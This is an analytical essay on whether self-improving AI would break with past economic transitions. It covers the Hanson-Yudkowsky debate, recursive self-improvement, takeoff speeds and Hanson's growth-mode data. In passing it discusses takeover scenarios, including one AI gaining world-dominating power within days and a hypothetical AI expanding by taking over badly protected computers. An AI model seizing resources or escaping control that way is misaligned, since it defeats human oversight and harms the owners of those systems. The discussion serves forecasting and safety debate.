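# Would fast, self-improving AI differ in kind from earlier transitions in history?

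## What is claimed, and the terms it uses

The pace of change on Earth has risen sharply and stayed high a few times, usually listed as the arrival of the first animal brains, the first humans, farming and industry. Artificial intelligence (AI) may bring another such rise, especially if AI systems become able to do the research that improves them. Forecasters disagree about whether this would be the same kind of event as the earlier ones. If it is, the earlier ones offer some guide to how fast it would go and who would gain. Otherwise, forecasters have to reason from a theory of the causes at work, with very few past cases to check it against.

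The argument that fast, self-improving AI would differ in kind goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; often dated 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought people would never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

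Good's short argument gives no quantities. It works only if each round of design brings a worthwhile gain. If each round brought half the gain of the one before, the total gain would never exceed twice the first, and there would be no explosion.

Most later discussion starts from an exchange of blog posts in 2008 between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprinted the posts with comments by both men. In June 2008 Hanson extrapolated from the series of earlier speed-ups that the next one would take a few years at most and would leave the economy doubling every week to month. Yudkowsky answered that he would not extend that trend beyond the arrival of an AI that improves its own source code, because until then whatever did the improving (first natural selection, later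 human brains) had stayed almost fixed while its products accumulated. They returned to the question at length in November.

By Hanson's summary, he and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence more likely than not within a century, and both expected its impact and risk to be almost without precedent. Later accounts tend to obscure this agreement. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a retelling for a general audience, presents Hanson's view as gradual, with inventions building on one another over decades or centuries. His view is gradual only compared with Yudkowsky's, since an economy that doubles every month grows about four-thousandfold in a year.

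### The terms

A transition is a rare event after which growth or adaptation is much faster, such as the start of farming or industry. In 2008 Hanson called all such events "singularities", and Yudkowsky complained that using one word for brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI came close to assuming Hanson's conclusion. Hanson thought that anyone can describe a new thing as wholly new or as another case of something familiar, depending on which features they pick, and that the task is to pick features relevant to the question. Defining a transition only by the speed-up leaves their dispute open.

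The substrate of a mind is the physical medium it runs in, such as neurons or silicon chips. The argument does not depend on whether a machine on a new substrate would be conscious. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) take intelligence to mean an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and a machine could have that ability without being conscious.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each improvement to a system raises its ability to make the next one. In Yudkowsky's example, programmers ask an AI for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI itself uses the old algorithm, it can install the new one and start its next task with a better memory. He wanted to reserve the term for cases like this. Farming does not qualify, because it fed more inventors without redesigning their brains.

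Read loosely, the definition also fits a workshop whose tools help make better tools, and Hanson began the November exchange with an example of this kind. In the 1960s, Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the mouse and an early hypertext system, set out to use computer tools to improve computer tools. His ideas lasted, but his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson asked why a small team of AI minds should do so much better. Yudkowsky found the comparison baffling because Engelbart's tools didn't change the brains of the people who used them.

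A takeoff is the rise of AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A hard takeoff takes hours to months, and a soft takeoff takes years or decades. The definition on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place, also requires a hard takeoff to be local, meaning that it happens in one place while the rest of the world stays the same. It is better to treat speed and location separately, as Yudkowsky did when he remarked that most critics rejected the "fast" part of his scenario while Hanson rejected the "local" part.

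Recursive self-improvement is also separate from the speed of takeoff. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, notes that a hard takeoff does not require it, and that Yudkowsky has come to think ordinary improvement of AI by humans may produce large enough leaps before AI systems begin to improve themselves. According to the same article, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, considers an intelligence explosion very likely but still predicts a slow takeoff.

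A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular scanned brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. It matters here because it would run a mind on computer hardware without changing the mind's design.

### Three things "in kind" can mean

Someone who says that self-improving AI would differ in kind from farming or industry may mean that growth would be much faster. They may mean that nobody could have forecast the event, even roughly, from earlier transitions. Or they may mean a local takeoff, in which one project gains most of the new ability while everyone else lags. People often assert all three together, but none implies the others.

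Suppose engineers produce the first brain emulation that costs less to run than a skilled worker's wage. Dozens of firms might then start selling emulations within a year of one another, and the world economy might come to double every month. Growth would be far faster than ever before, but it would have been predictable from Hanson's series, and no single firm would have captured most of the gains.

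Emulations might instead stay expensive, be used in only a few professions, and shorten the economy's doubling time only to ten years. Growth would not be explosive and no one would dominate, but the forecast doubling time of a week to a month would be too short by a factor of more than a hundred. Or a government might seize the only working project and reserve it for espionage and war. Output would then grow as it did before, with no break in the economic record, but the government would have a lead that no rival could close.

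A local takeoff would differ from the transitions of the last ten thousand years, but it would have earlier precedents. Hanson pointed out that our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other, and that humans gained an enormous lead over other animals. The gains from farming and industry spread much more widely. He thought this was mainly because know-how passes easily between human groups but hardly at all from humans to chimpanzees.

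The best-known numbers from the debate concern this local scenario. In November 2008 Hanson gave a chance of under 1% that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to put the chance at over 10%. In his printed reply, Yudkowsky did not address that figure and credited Good with the idea.

Both figures are for a combination of conditions (one system, written by hand, sudden, overwhelming), so a low probability for the combination doesn't mean that each condition is unlikely. In a comment on another post of the same day, Hanson gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the historical series would not continue roughly as it had. So although he was close to sure that no single system would suddenly take over, he was far from sure that the past was a good guide. Yudkowsky was more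 confident that the series would not continue. In the comments under *Optimization and the Singularity*, his June post, a reader asked what he would say if Hanson turned out to be right about the doubling time and the absence of major harm. He replied that this was a low-probability event on his model.

The estimates are also dated because they concern "hand-coded" AI. Companies now train their leading AI systems on data, and nobody writes the resulting mind line by line. Applying the 2008 odds to these systems would require further argument.

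### The argument in steps

In November Hanson tried to summarize Yudkowsky's case for him. His version began with a machine that can rewrite all its own code and ended with one computer going, in a few days, from below human intelligence to the ability to take over the world. Yudkowsky replied with a formulation of his own, so neither text is an agreed statement. A fuller version, with the change of substrate included, needs at least these premises:

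1. Machines will come to do the work of designing minds at least as well as the best human researchers.
2. These machines will run on silicon, so that they or their owners can copy them, speed them up, and read and edit their workings exactly.
3. They will use this access to redesign how they think, as well as adding to what they know.
4. Each redesign will help with the next one by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.
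5. In earlier transitions the process that did the improving stayed almost unchanged, so the growth rates of those transitions are a poor guide to a process that rewrites itself.
6. The first project to reach this point will improve faster than its rivals can copy or buy its discoveries.

Premises 1 to 4 support the claim of much faster growth. The claim that the past is no guide also requires premise 5, and the claim of a local takeoff requires premise 6. Someone can accept the first four and reject the sixth, which is roughly the view of people who expect a fast but widely shared takeoff.

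Premise 3 does not follow from premise 2, because a machine that can alter every part of itself may be unable to identify which changes would help. Hanson made this objection in June 2008. The argument depends most on premise 4, which Yudkowsky did not treat as certain. He expected a self-improving system to stall if it started below some threshold of ability and to improve explosively if it started above it.

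The premises also don't establish how fast the improvement would be in calendar time. Gains could compound with every round even if each round took a decade because the redesign had to wait for new chips or slow experiments. An argument from these premises to a hard takeoff must also show that the rounds are short.

### Two changes, four cases

Premises 2 and 3 describe different changes, and past and imagined cases show that they can come separately.

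| | Design of the mind left alone | Mind redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| **Biological substrate** | Farming: many more people, with the same brains | Intelligence-enhancing drugs: slightly better brains, still made of neurons |
| **Silicon substrate** | A faithfully copied emulation: a human mind on a computer | Self-improving AI: a mind on a computer that rewrites its own workings |

The drugs are an example from Yudkowsky, who imagined a series of them, each adding five IQ points. He said he could well believe that the economy's doubling time would then become something like seven years. He was willing to make that forecast because the drugs would change the mind's design only slightly. For the same reason, they are a weak example of their category in the table. A thorough redesign of the living brain, for instance by genetic engineering, would be a better match for self-improving AI, but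 nobody has attempted one.

Yudkowsky thought redesign mattered much more than the change of material. His first reaction to Hanson's emulation scenario was that emulations are "just people in silicon instead of carbon", so a world of them would be more of the same, only faster. He went on to doubt that anyone able to make emulations much cheaper to run would leave their minds unimproved. By contrast, the only event he would compare in size to the step from non-recursive to recursive improvement was the origin of life. He did expect engineers who think a million times faster than humans to make faster progress, but he treated silicon's speed as one contributing factor among several.

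So the claim that AI would break with every earlier transition because both changes arrive together is stronger than the one Yudkowsky mainly defended. It requires the two changes to have some effect together that neither has alone. One candidate is that silicon makes a mind easy to copy, test, edit and restore, which makes redesign practical, and redesign raises what the mind can do with each hour of computing time.

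If the world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, Yudkowsky's drugs, which would cut that to seven, would roughly double the growth rate. If emulation alone cut the doubling time to a month, the slow end of Hanson's forecast, and the two effects simply multiplied, the doubling time would fall to about two weeks. That is still within the range Hanson drew from the historical series. These are rough guesses about imaginary inventions, and a deeper redesign than the drugs would deserve a larger factor. Still, adding redesign to a new substrate does not take growth outside Hanson's forecast unless redesign also improves the ability to redesign.

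## The theoretical argument that self-redesign breaks with the past

Yudkowsky supports premise 5, that earlier transitions left the improving process almost unchanged, with a general account of where good designs come from.

### The protected level

An optimization process is any process that finds rare, good designs in a large space of possibilities. Putting a car's parts together at random would almost never produce something that could travel, so a working car is a sign that some process searched for its design. Natural selection and human thought are both optimization processes. In his June 2008 post, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint as *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky separates the things being improved (the object level) from the process that improves them (the meta level). Before humans, cats and butterflies were on the object level, and natural selection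 was on the meta level.

A better eye helps a cat survive and may make further adaptations possible, but it does not change how mutation and selection work. Yudkowsky therefore calls natural selection a protected level, meaning a process that produces improvements but is barely changed by them. He allows a few exceptions, such as sexual reproduction, and thinks evolution ran faster after each one.

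Yudkowsky sees the same pattern in human culture. Discoveries lead to further discoveries, but the brains that make them have the same parts as the brains of the first farmers. Writing and science do teach people to think better, which slightly improves the process of discovery itself, but he considers this effect shallow. The first person to work out Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, could not rewire their own brain to follow it. When a reader objected that brains rewire themselves throughout life, Yudkowsky replied that by "constant brains" he meant constant rules for learning, not fixed connections.

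An AI that could rewrite its whole design would still depend on fixed things such as the laws of physics, but it could change everything that did the optimizing. Yudkowsky thought this had never been true of anything since the first replicator.

His December post *Recursive Self-Improvement* divides the process more finely, into five levels whose boundaries he admits are partly arbitrary.

| Level | In human history | In a self-improving AI |
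|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive: what builds the mind | Natural selection | Human programmers, and later the AI |
| Cognitive: the machinery of thought | Neural circuits | The AI's own algorithms |
| Metaknowledge: how to find things out | Science, mathematics | Methods it inherits or invents |
| Knowledge | How gravity works | Facts about the world and its own design |
| Object level: particular problems | Building a bridge | Any task, including the redesign of its algorithms |

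An AI's object-level work can become work at the top level, because one of the problems it solves may be how to build a better version of itself. This never happens with human work. Engineers who build bridges, for example, don't redesign natural selection.

### Folding the curve

Yudkowsky calls this "folding" the curve in on itself, and he explains it with a bond. Suppose a $100 bond pays $10 a year and its owner spends the money. After fifty years the owner has received $500. A second owner, who starts with an identical bond but uses every payment to buy more bonds at the same interest rate, gains about $11,600 over the same period. The first owner's total income is y = m × t, where m is the yearly payment and t is time. The second owner's holdings grow in proportion to their current value, dy/dt = m × y, where m is now the interest rate, so they grow exponentially.

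He did not think anyone could describe a self-improving AI by solving an equation like this. The example is meant to show why a trend from a period without reinvestment is a bad guide to a period with it.

A single act of reinvestment does very little. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another of Yudkowsky's posts from the 2008 exchange, a friend who earns $100,000 a year buys one bond, now earns $100,500, and asks whether that counts as recursion. Yudkowsky answers that the friend must keep reinvesting the payments. He also gives the example of a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. An optimizing compiler can process its own code and become perhaps 50% faster, but repeating the process brings no further gain because the faster version applies the same optimizations. Another example is EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980 to invent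 and revise its own rules of thumb. It improved some of the rules it used for improving rules, went through a few more rounds of improvement, and then stalled.

Yudkowsky used a nuclear chain reaction to illustrate the difference between programs that stall, like these two, and programs that explode. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to 0.9994 further neutrons but grows if each leads to 1.0006, though the underlying physics is the same. He thought a takeoff slow enough for people to follow would require returns to diminish at almost exactly the right rate, and he called that narrow range the soft-takeoff keyhole.

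He had some historical evidence that returns would not diminish quickly. Selection pressure on brains was roughly constant, and progress seems to have been steady or slightly accelerating, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. Human intelligence also did not need a hundred times the hardware of a chimpanzee's, since the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. Human brains then hardly changed, yet they produced technology at an exponential rate or faster. He thought it would be odd if progress kept a familiar pace once intelligence and technology each improved the other.

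This evidence is weaker than it first looks. Yudkowsky withdrew part of it in a postscript to the December post. He was fairly confident that output had grown exponentially, but much less so that knowledge had. He also noted that deliberate design might meet diminishing returns where blind evolution did not. In *Hard Takeoff*, published the next day, he dismissed this possibility as a made-up story and asked why design should become hard at or before the human level instead of far beyond it. That is a fair challenge to someone who expects AI to stall at human ability, but it has less force against someone who expects AI to go far beyond humans over thirty years.

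The chain reaction also shows how much the speed of growth depends on the length of each round. With 1.0006 new neutrons for each old one, the reaction doubles in about 1,155 rounds, which takes 19 minutes if each round lasts a second and 96 years if each lasts a month. A reader of *Hard Takeoff* made a related complaint, that the growth constant in the bond equation can take any value and the equation sets no threshold between fast and slow growth.

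Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the keyhole is the human timescale. Possible rates of progress range from geological ages to fractions of a second, and only a small part of that range would look like years or decades to us. He compared this to temperature. Most places in the universe are far too hot or too cold to live in, and Earth seems normal only because we live here. Phil, the commenter who had pressed him on his timescales, answered that an AI's speed is not a random draw from that range. People will do all the early work on it, possibly for many years, and even afterwards it will depend for a time on a human economy for parts. I. J. Good's machine would face the same constraint. Phil's argument seems to me the better one for the early part of a takeoff, though it has little bearing on what happens once machines supply their own inputs.

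### What silicon adds

Speed is the most obvious advantage. *Hard Takeoff* contrasts chips that run at two billion cycles a second with neurons that fire about a hundred times a second at best. A one-second human thought can therefore involve only about a hundred steps in sequence, and Yudkowsky suspected that the brain runs so many processes in parallel mainly to make up for this. The ratio between the two rates is twenty million, but he usually spoke of minds running a million times faster than human ones, which would complete a year of thought in about 32 seconds. A reader objected that a ratio of clock speeds is not a ratio of thinking speeds, because one chip cycle does far less than billions of neurons do in the same moment. The objection is correct, and nobody in the exchange had a measurement of the ratio of thinking speeds.

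Size is another advantage. Hominid brains grew about fivefold in five million years, while a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. Yudkowsky thought that enlarging one mind would achieve more than adding separate minds, which is all that farming did. Four chimpanzees together can't match one human, and a thousand scientists who divide a field's papers among themselves can't connect the ideas as well as one scientist who had read them all. He pointed out that people who believe groups are superior have never compared a hundred humans with one mind fifty times the size, though he hadn't made that comparison either.

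Software also permits experiments that living brains do not. An engineer, or the AI itself, can copy a program exactly, change one component in one copy, run both on the same tasks and keep whichever does better. If the change does damage, the saved version remains. One reader of the December post expected that an AI modifying its own mind would leave far more dead AIs than live ones. With saved copies, that failure rate might be acceptable.

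*Hard Takeoff* gives a numerical example of how the new substrate and the redesign of the mind could reinforce each other. An AI running on a thousand processors is improving itself so slowly that the changes it has planned will take fifty years. It then acquires ten thousand times as much computing power, by renting it or by taking over badly protected computers. Yudkowsky supposes that this might make its work only ten times faster, so that the planned changes take five years. Every later improvement to the code also runs on all the new hardware, so it does more to speed up the next one. Without self-redesign, the extra hardware would have given only a single boost.

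A mind that runs on a computer may still be hard to edit. Another reader guessed in 2008 that a real AI would consist of a small learning program and a vast number of learned coefficients, and that the AI might understand those coefficients no better than we understand our neurons. That is a good description of the systems companies now train. The reader conceded that such an AI could still build a better successor, and someone else replied that for an AI this is much the same as improving itself. If so, the cycle of self-improvement can continue, but each round requires training a new system, which may take far longer than editing a line of code.

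### The drugs and the AI

Yudkowsky also thought that an extrapolation from history leaves out the cause of the next transition. A forecast made only from the dates and sizes of earlier transitions gives a doubling time of weeks whether his imaginary drugs or a self-improving AI set off the next one. He gave a doubling time of seven years for the drugs and none for a self-improving AI, but he did not see how one forecast could cover both.

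Eight of the drugs, at five IQ points each, would raise the average from 100 to 140. In the comments on his December post, Yudkowsky considered a generation born with that average through genetic changes. He thought the effect on society might be almost inconceivable. But he didn't think it would be an intelligence explosion, because people understand too little about how genes shape brains, and each round of changes would have to wait eighteen years for the children to grow up.

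The drugs are slightly recursive too, since cleverer chemists could design the next drug sooner. They differ from the AI only in degree, in how much each round adds and how long it takes. This does not refute Yudkowsky, because a difference of degree can still decide whether a process is above the threshold. But he needs evidence about the size and length of the rounds, as well as the observation that a loop exists.

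Hanson can also answer that farming and industry had very different causes and still fit one series. A forecast that ignores causes may work if some factor common to all the transitions, such as the time a new practice takes to spread, sets the pace. The question is then whether self-improving AI would share that factor.

### The weak inside view

Taking the outside view means forecasting from the record of similar cases, and taking the inside view means forecasting from a model of the causes at work. Yudkowsky agreed that detailed inside views often mislead. In *The Weak Inside View* (2008), he defended a modest version that predicts only the direction of a change. With it, he could say that progress should speed up at some point, but not that the doubling time should fall by half.

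His main example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, often restated as a doubling of computing speed. In 2008 he would not have bet against someone who extended the trend to 2015. But he objected to extending it past the arrival of superintelligence, because human engineers produced the trend and all the data came from a period when their brains ran at one speed. He expected progress to speed up if minds that think a million times faster took over the work. In general, he distrusted any forecast that carries a pattern across a change in whatever produced the pattern.

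One reader replied that computers already help to design chips, and that each generation has needed more of this help just to keep the doubling time constant, because the easy improvements go first. The reader added that following the graph had worked well, and that people who tried to outguess it in either direction had usually failed. Yudkowsky answered with a calculation: if Moore's Law simply continued, minds running at a million times human speed would do ten million years of thinking in ten years, and chips would become only a hundred times faster. He found this absurd, and said he did not know how to take the disagreement further.

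Growing machine assistance has not so far produced runaway progress in chips, and a theory of feedback should explain why. But helping with part of a job is different from doing all of it. If machines do half the work and people do the other half, even infinitely fast machines can only double the speed. Past data on partial assistance are therefore of little use for predicting what would happen once people did none of the work, though they are more useful for predicting the years before that.

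Another reader asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a six-month takeoff while disclaiming all quantitative predictions. He replied with an analogy to astronomers, who may not know exactly where an asteroid will go but still know that it must pass through a very small region of space to hit the Earth. The analogy works only if he can estimate the size of the region, and he had no accepted way to do that for takeoff speeds.

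Yudkowsky also admitted that he could think of no historical case where a weak inside view had conflicted with a trend, so neither method had a track record against the other. In *Surprised by Brains*, also from 2008, he invented one. A Believer and a Skeptic argue about the first hominids, and the Skeptic wrongly expects little from brains because evolution has always worked slowly. But Yudkowsky chose the case knowing how it ended, and the dialogue doesn't show how many other believers in a coming break were mistaken.

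### Tested and untested abstractions

When Hanson and Yudkowsky met in Oxford before the debate, Hanson suggested using production functions, equations that relate economic output to inputs such as labor and capital. He also proposed checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted recorded growth rates. Yudkowsky wrote in *The Weak Inside View* that the idea had never occurred to him. Hanson objected that economists had tried their abstractions on many cases and thrown out some that failed, whereas nobody had tested "optimization power" or "recursion" in the same way, so it was hard to know how far to trust a forecast made with them.

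Yudkowsky replied that an abstraction too coarse to describe the new feedback loop cannot predict what the loop will do, however well the abstraction worked before the loop existed. He compared this to applying the ordinary gas laws to a gas that has collapsed into a black hole. Hanson did not deny that there was a loop, but he argued that earlier innovations had also opened new channels of growth that made further growth easier. For him, the issue was how closely an AI that changes its own architecture resembles those cases. A comment under *Recursion, Magic* (2008) develops the same idea, arguing that many important innovations let people deliberately change something they had previously just inherited. On this view, the design of minds would be the next of many such things.

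Hanson's objection is a good reason to treat Yudkowsky's conclusions as very uncertain. But it gives little support for extrapolating from the trend instead, because economists have not tested their models on economies where workers can be redesigned either.

### Being able to change and knowing what to change

Hanson's second objection, to premise 3, is that access to a design does not bring the wisdom to improve it. He illustrated this with New York in *Is the City-ularity Near?*, a 2010 post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. He estimated that real estate in and around the city made up over 30% of the value of all real estate in developed countries in 2002. The city's layout dates largely from the time of horses and typewriters, so a better design ought to be worth trillions. But nobody expects a group of geniuses to discover a theory of cities, build the ideal one and use the profits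 to take over the world. Cities work well because people got many details right, and Hanson thought the same was true of minds.

Yudkowsky's answer relies on what he calls insight, knowledge about the structure of a problem that makes many solutions easier to find. Calculus did this for physics. In chess, the computer Deep Blue had to search enormous numbers of positions, while Garry Kasparov could play at a similar level by recognizing patterns. An AI with insight into minds would not have to adjust them one detail at a time. A commenter under *Recursion, Magic* asked whether there was any evidence that such insight applies to creating intelligence. Natural selection produced minds without any understanding, but it took hundreds of millions of years.

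Another reader raised a practical version of the problem. An AI that sets out to write a better memory algorithm has to decide what counts as better, since the new one may store things faster but retrieve them less reliably. Yudkowsky expected a reasonably advanced AI to know what each part of its mind was for and how much its other tasks depended on that part. He conceded that without this knowledge, self-rewriting would be harder and human programmers would probably dominate the AI's development. He therefore accepted that access alone is not enough, and the dispute is about how soon an AI would gain the necessary understanding.

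Lenat concluded from EURISKO that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little, and he went on to build Cyc, a large store of common-sense facts that people entered by hand. Hanson found this plausible and noted that if architecture matters less than knowledge, an intelligence explosion from better architecture is less likely. Yudkowsky dismissed Cyc's contents as words with no understanding behind them. Later systems fit neither position neatly. Their builders did not enter the facts by hand, but much of what the systems can do comes from what they learned from data, and a better algorithm alone does not supply that.

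### Engelbart and UberTool

Hanson's third objection starts from an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools by using each to improve the others. It would keep the best versions to itself until its costs were low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor. Tools have always helped to make other tools, he wrote, and such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, only three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

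Engelbart came closer to this plan than anyone else Hanson knew of. By 1968, when his team demonstrated its work to a thousand computer professionals, it had a long head start on the most powerful invention of the century and used its own tools. Yet the team did not become radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson doubted that it merely lacked a few insights. He thought that even if Engelbart had traveled forward in time to see modern software, the result would have been much the same, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

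Yudkowsky attributed the difference mainly to how quickly and directly a competitor's output becomes part of what it works with. Engelbart's tools did not change his team's brains, which still did most of the work. If tools account for a fifth of the effort of inventing new tools, and human thought for the rest, even perfect tools would make the team only 25% faster, and further rounds of improvement could not raise that limit. On these assumptions, Engelbart's failure to race ahead is what Yudkowsky's theory predicts. One commenter doubted that the effect of tools could be so small, and asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that an office worker with modern computers was only 10% more productive than one with 1950 equipment.

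Another reply to Yudkowsky is to count people and their tools as one system. Tools now do much of an engineer's mental work, and they have improved enormously. On this view, humanity has been redesigning its own thinking for decades, and the protected level has gradually shrunk. An abrupt break when self-improving AI arrives is then less likely, unless the brain's share of the work, the last part to become open to redesign, is also what limits the rest of the system.

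Hanson's remark about thousands of small improvements still holds after Yudkowsky's reply. An AI project that must get those improvements from the outside world will progress only as fast as that world does, and will find it hard to keep them secret. But the comparison with Engelbart does not apply to a project that can produce the improvements internally, with many copies of the AI working at once.

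### Where the threshold lies

In 2008 Yudkowsky expected the main explosion to come when an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on artificial intelligence, rather than just edit its own code. He guessed, without much confidence, that an AI would reach this threshold at about the time its general abilities approached a human's. In a comment on *Sustained Strong Recursion* he told Hanson that most AIs would never take off, and that a system whose output is flat or bounded could stay stuck for a billion years. A reader of *Hard Takeoff* pointed out that such a demanding threshold might give people years or decades of warning.

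Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed these questions with Yudkowsky in 2021, later criticized him for relying too heavily on one powerful abstraction. Recursive self-improvement is open to this criticism because it focuses on the moment when an AI takes over its own design. It describes that endpoint well but is a poor description of the period before it, when an AI may do a tenth of the research on its successor, then a third, then most of it, with people doing the rest.

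Yudkowsky never claimed that recursion was the only possible source of a sudden jump. *Hard Takeoff* calls recursion the sharpest break with the past but adds that humans broke with the past without it. Since chimpanzees and humans have similar brain anatomy, he tentatively suggested that a few late changes may have made a very large difference. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) gives another possible explanation, that one improvement led to the next. For example, modeling other individuals may have helped hominids model themselves.

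AISafety.info attributes to him a later view that human research alone might produce large enough leaps, which gives these other sources more weight. On this view, a fast takeoff is easier to reach because it no longer depends on crossing the threshold for self-improvement. Speed is also less closely linked to self-redesign. If people can take AI far beyond human ability by their own efforts, the break with the past comes while human brains are still doing the improving, so the loss of the protected level cannot explain it.

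## The economic record of earlier transitions

Hanson expects the next transition to resemble earlier ones mainly because of a pattern he found in two million years of estimated economic output.

### The data and the growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes history as a series of growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a steady rate. The paper's May 2000 revision uses 54 estimates of world product, the total value of everything people produce. Most of the estimates come from the economic historian Brad DeLong.

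Nobody measured world output before modern times, so DeLong inferred it from population estimates, reasoning that most people lived near subsistence. His "world product" figures are therefore little more than population counts for most of the record. For dates before 10,000 BC, Hanson replaced DeLong's figures with two newer population estimates of about ten thousand people in 2 million BC and about half a million in 750,000 BC.

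He first tried adding several exponential curves. A slow curve with a large head start dominates such a sum until a faster one overtakes it. Four curves, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, fitted the data with an average error of 1.8%. But the 58-year curve matched no obvious historical period and seemed only to make the shift from farming to industry gradual enough to fit the data.

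Hanson's preferred model therefore combines an old mode x and a new mode y as (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a), a formula known as constant elasticity of substitution (CES). When a is 1, this is an ordinary sum. A large value of a makes the switch between modes sudden, and a value near zero makes it very slow. The best fit had a = 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labor, and a = 0.094 for industry, which developed alongside farming. With this formula, three modes were enough, with an average error of 1.7%. Hanson added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison, though brain size is not a measure of output.

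| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings while it dominated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown | about 16 (of brain size) |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times | more than 9.2 |

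Hanson's preferred model, the CES model, approaches a doubling time of 6.3 years once the slow transition to industry is complete. The world economy has never doubled that fast. For 2020, when the old and new modes contribute equally, the model implies a doubling time of about twelve and a half years, but world product took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, according to Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. So growth has not sped up as the model implied. The simple sum had also done better when Hanson tested both models on data that stopped in 1900. It predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, while the CES model predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold.

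### From past speed-ups to the next doubling time

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that the size of each speed-up is a random draw from a distribution that stays the same over time. Each past speed-up is then a possible size for the next one, and dividing the present mode's doubling time by it gives a forecast. For example, the present doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks, so a speed-up of 250 times would shorten it to 1.3 weeks.

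| Present doubling time | Past speed-up applied to it | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 years (CES model) | Hunting to farming, 250 times | 1.3 weeks |
| 6.3 years | Brains to hunting, 150 times | 2.1 weeks |
| 6.3 years | Farming to industry, 140 times | 2.3 weeks |
| 15 years (simple sum) | Hunting to farming, 270 times | 3 weeks |
| 15 years | Brains to hunting, 150 times | 5 weeks |
| 15 years | Farming to the 58-year mode, 15 times | 1 year |
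| 15 years | The 58-year mode to industry, 4 times | 4 years |

The longest of these answers is about 160 times the shortest, although all of them come from one paper and one set of data. If the 58-year curve is only a by-product of the fitting, it makes more sense to measure the whole step from farming to industry in the simple sum. That step is a 57-fold speed-up, which gives a next doubling time of about three months.

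The better-known forecast of "a week to a month" appears in *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson's 2008 article in the magazine IEEE Spectrum. The article gives doubling times of about 250,000, 900 and 15 years for hunting, farming and industry, and speed-ups of 60 to 250 times. But 15 years divided by 250 is three weeks, and divided by 60 it is three months. Those speed-ups give a range of roughly one to five weeks only when applied to the older paper's doubling time of 6.3 years, which the article does not mention.

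Hanson's forecasts had changed before. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list message of June 1998, he expected a doubling time between one month and four years. No new transition had happened by December 2000, but that month's version of his paper gave the figure in days, though he wrote that the record only "weakly suggests" it.

In the CES model the three speed-ups are very similar, and Hanson remarked on how precise the resulting estimate was. Much of that precision comes from a 6.3-year doubling time that nobody has observed. If the speed-ups are independent draws from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the standard formula for predicting a fourth draw from three gives a 95% range of about three days to eight weeks for the next doubling time. With the 15-year doubling time instead, the speed-ups are 150, 270 and 57 times, and the range runs from about one day to more than five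 years. Three cases are too few to narrow the range much further, even if the speed-ups do all come from the same distribution.

Still, every answer in the table is extremely fast by present standards. A doubling time of four years means growth of 19% a year, about five times the recent rate. Hanson's version of history therefore does not support people who cite history as a reason to expect AI to change the economy gradually. If the pattern holds, growth will be explosive whatever invention starts it, because the calculation uses only growth rates. He argued separately that the most likely cause is a machine substitute for human labor, since wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. But he put the chance that the series would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

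The change would take time. According to IEEE Spectrum's article, if it were as gradual as the industrial revolution, the economy would be doubling annually within three years of the first clear departure from normal fluctuations, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. By the definitions used for AI takeoffs, this would begin as a soft takeoff, but growth would then become too fast for anyone to follow easily.

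The record is a much weaker guide to when the next transition would happen. If growth modes last for similar numbers of doublings, the CES model puts it in 1976, 1996 or 2072, depending on which earlier mode is used for comparison. Two of those dates have passed without a transition. Hanson took this to mean that one may be overdue, but it is equally consistent with modes not lasting for any regular number of doublings.

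### One accelerating curve

Other researchers see the same history as a single process that has been accelerating all along. In their simplest model, the growth rate of output y equals s × y^B, where s and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, growth gets faster as the economy gets larger, and output becomes infinite at a finite date. The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer fitted a model of this kind to population estimates.

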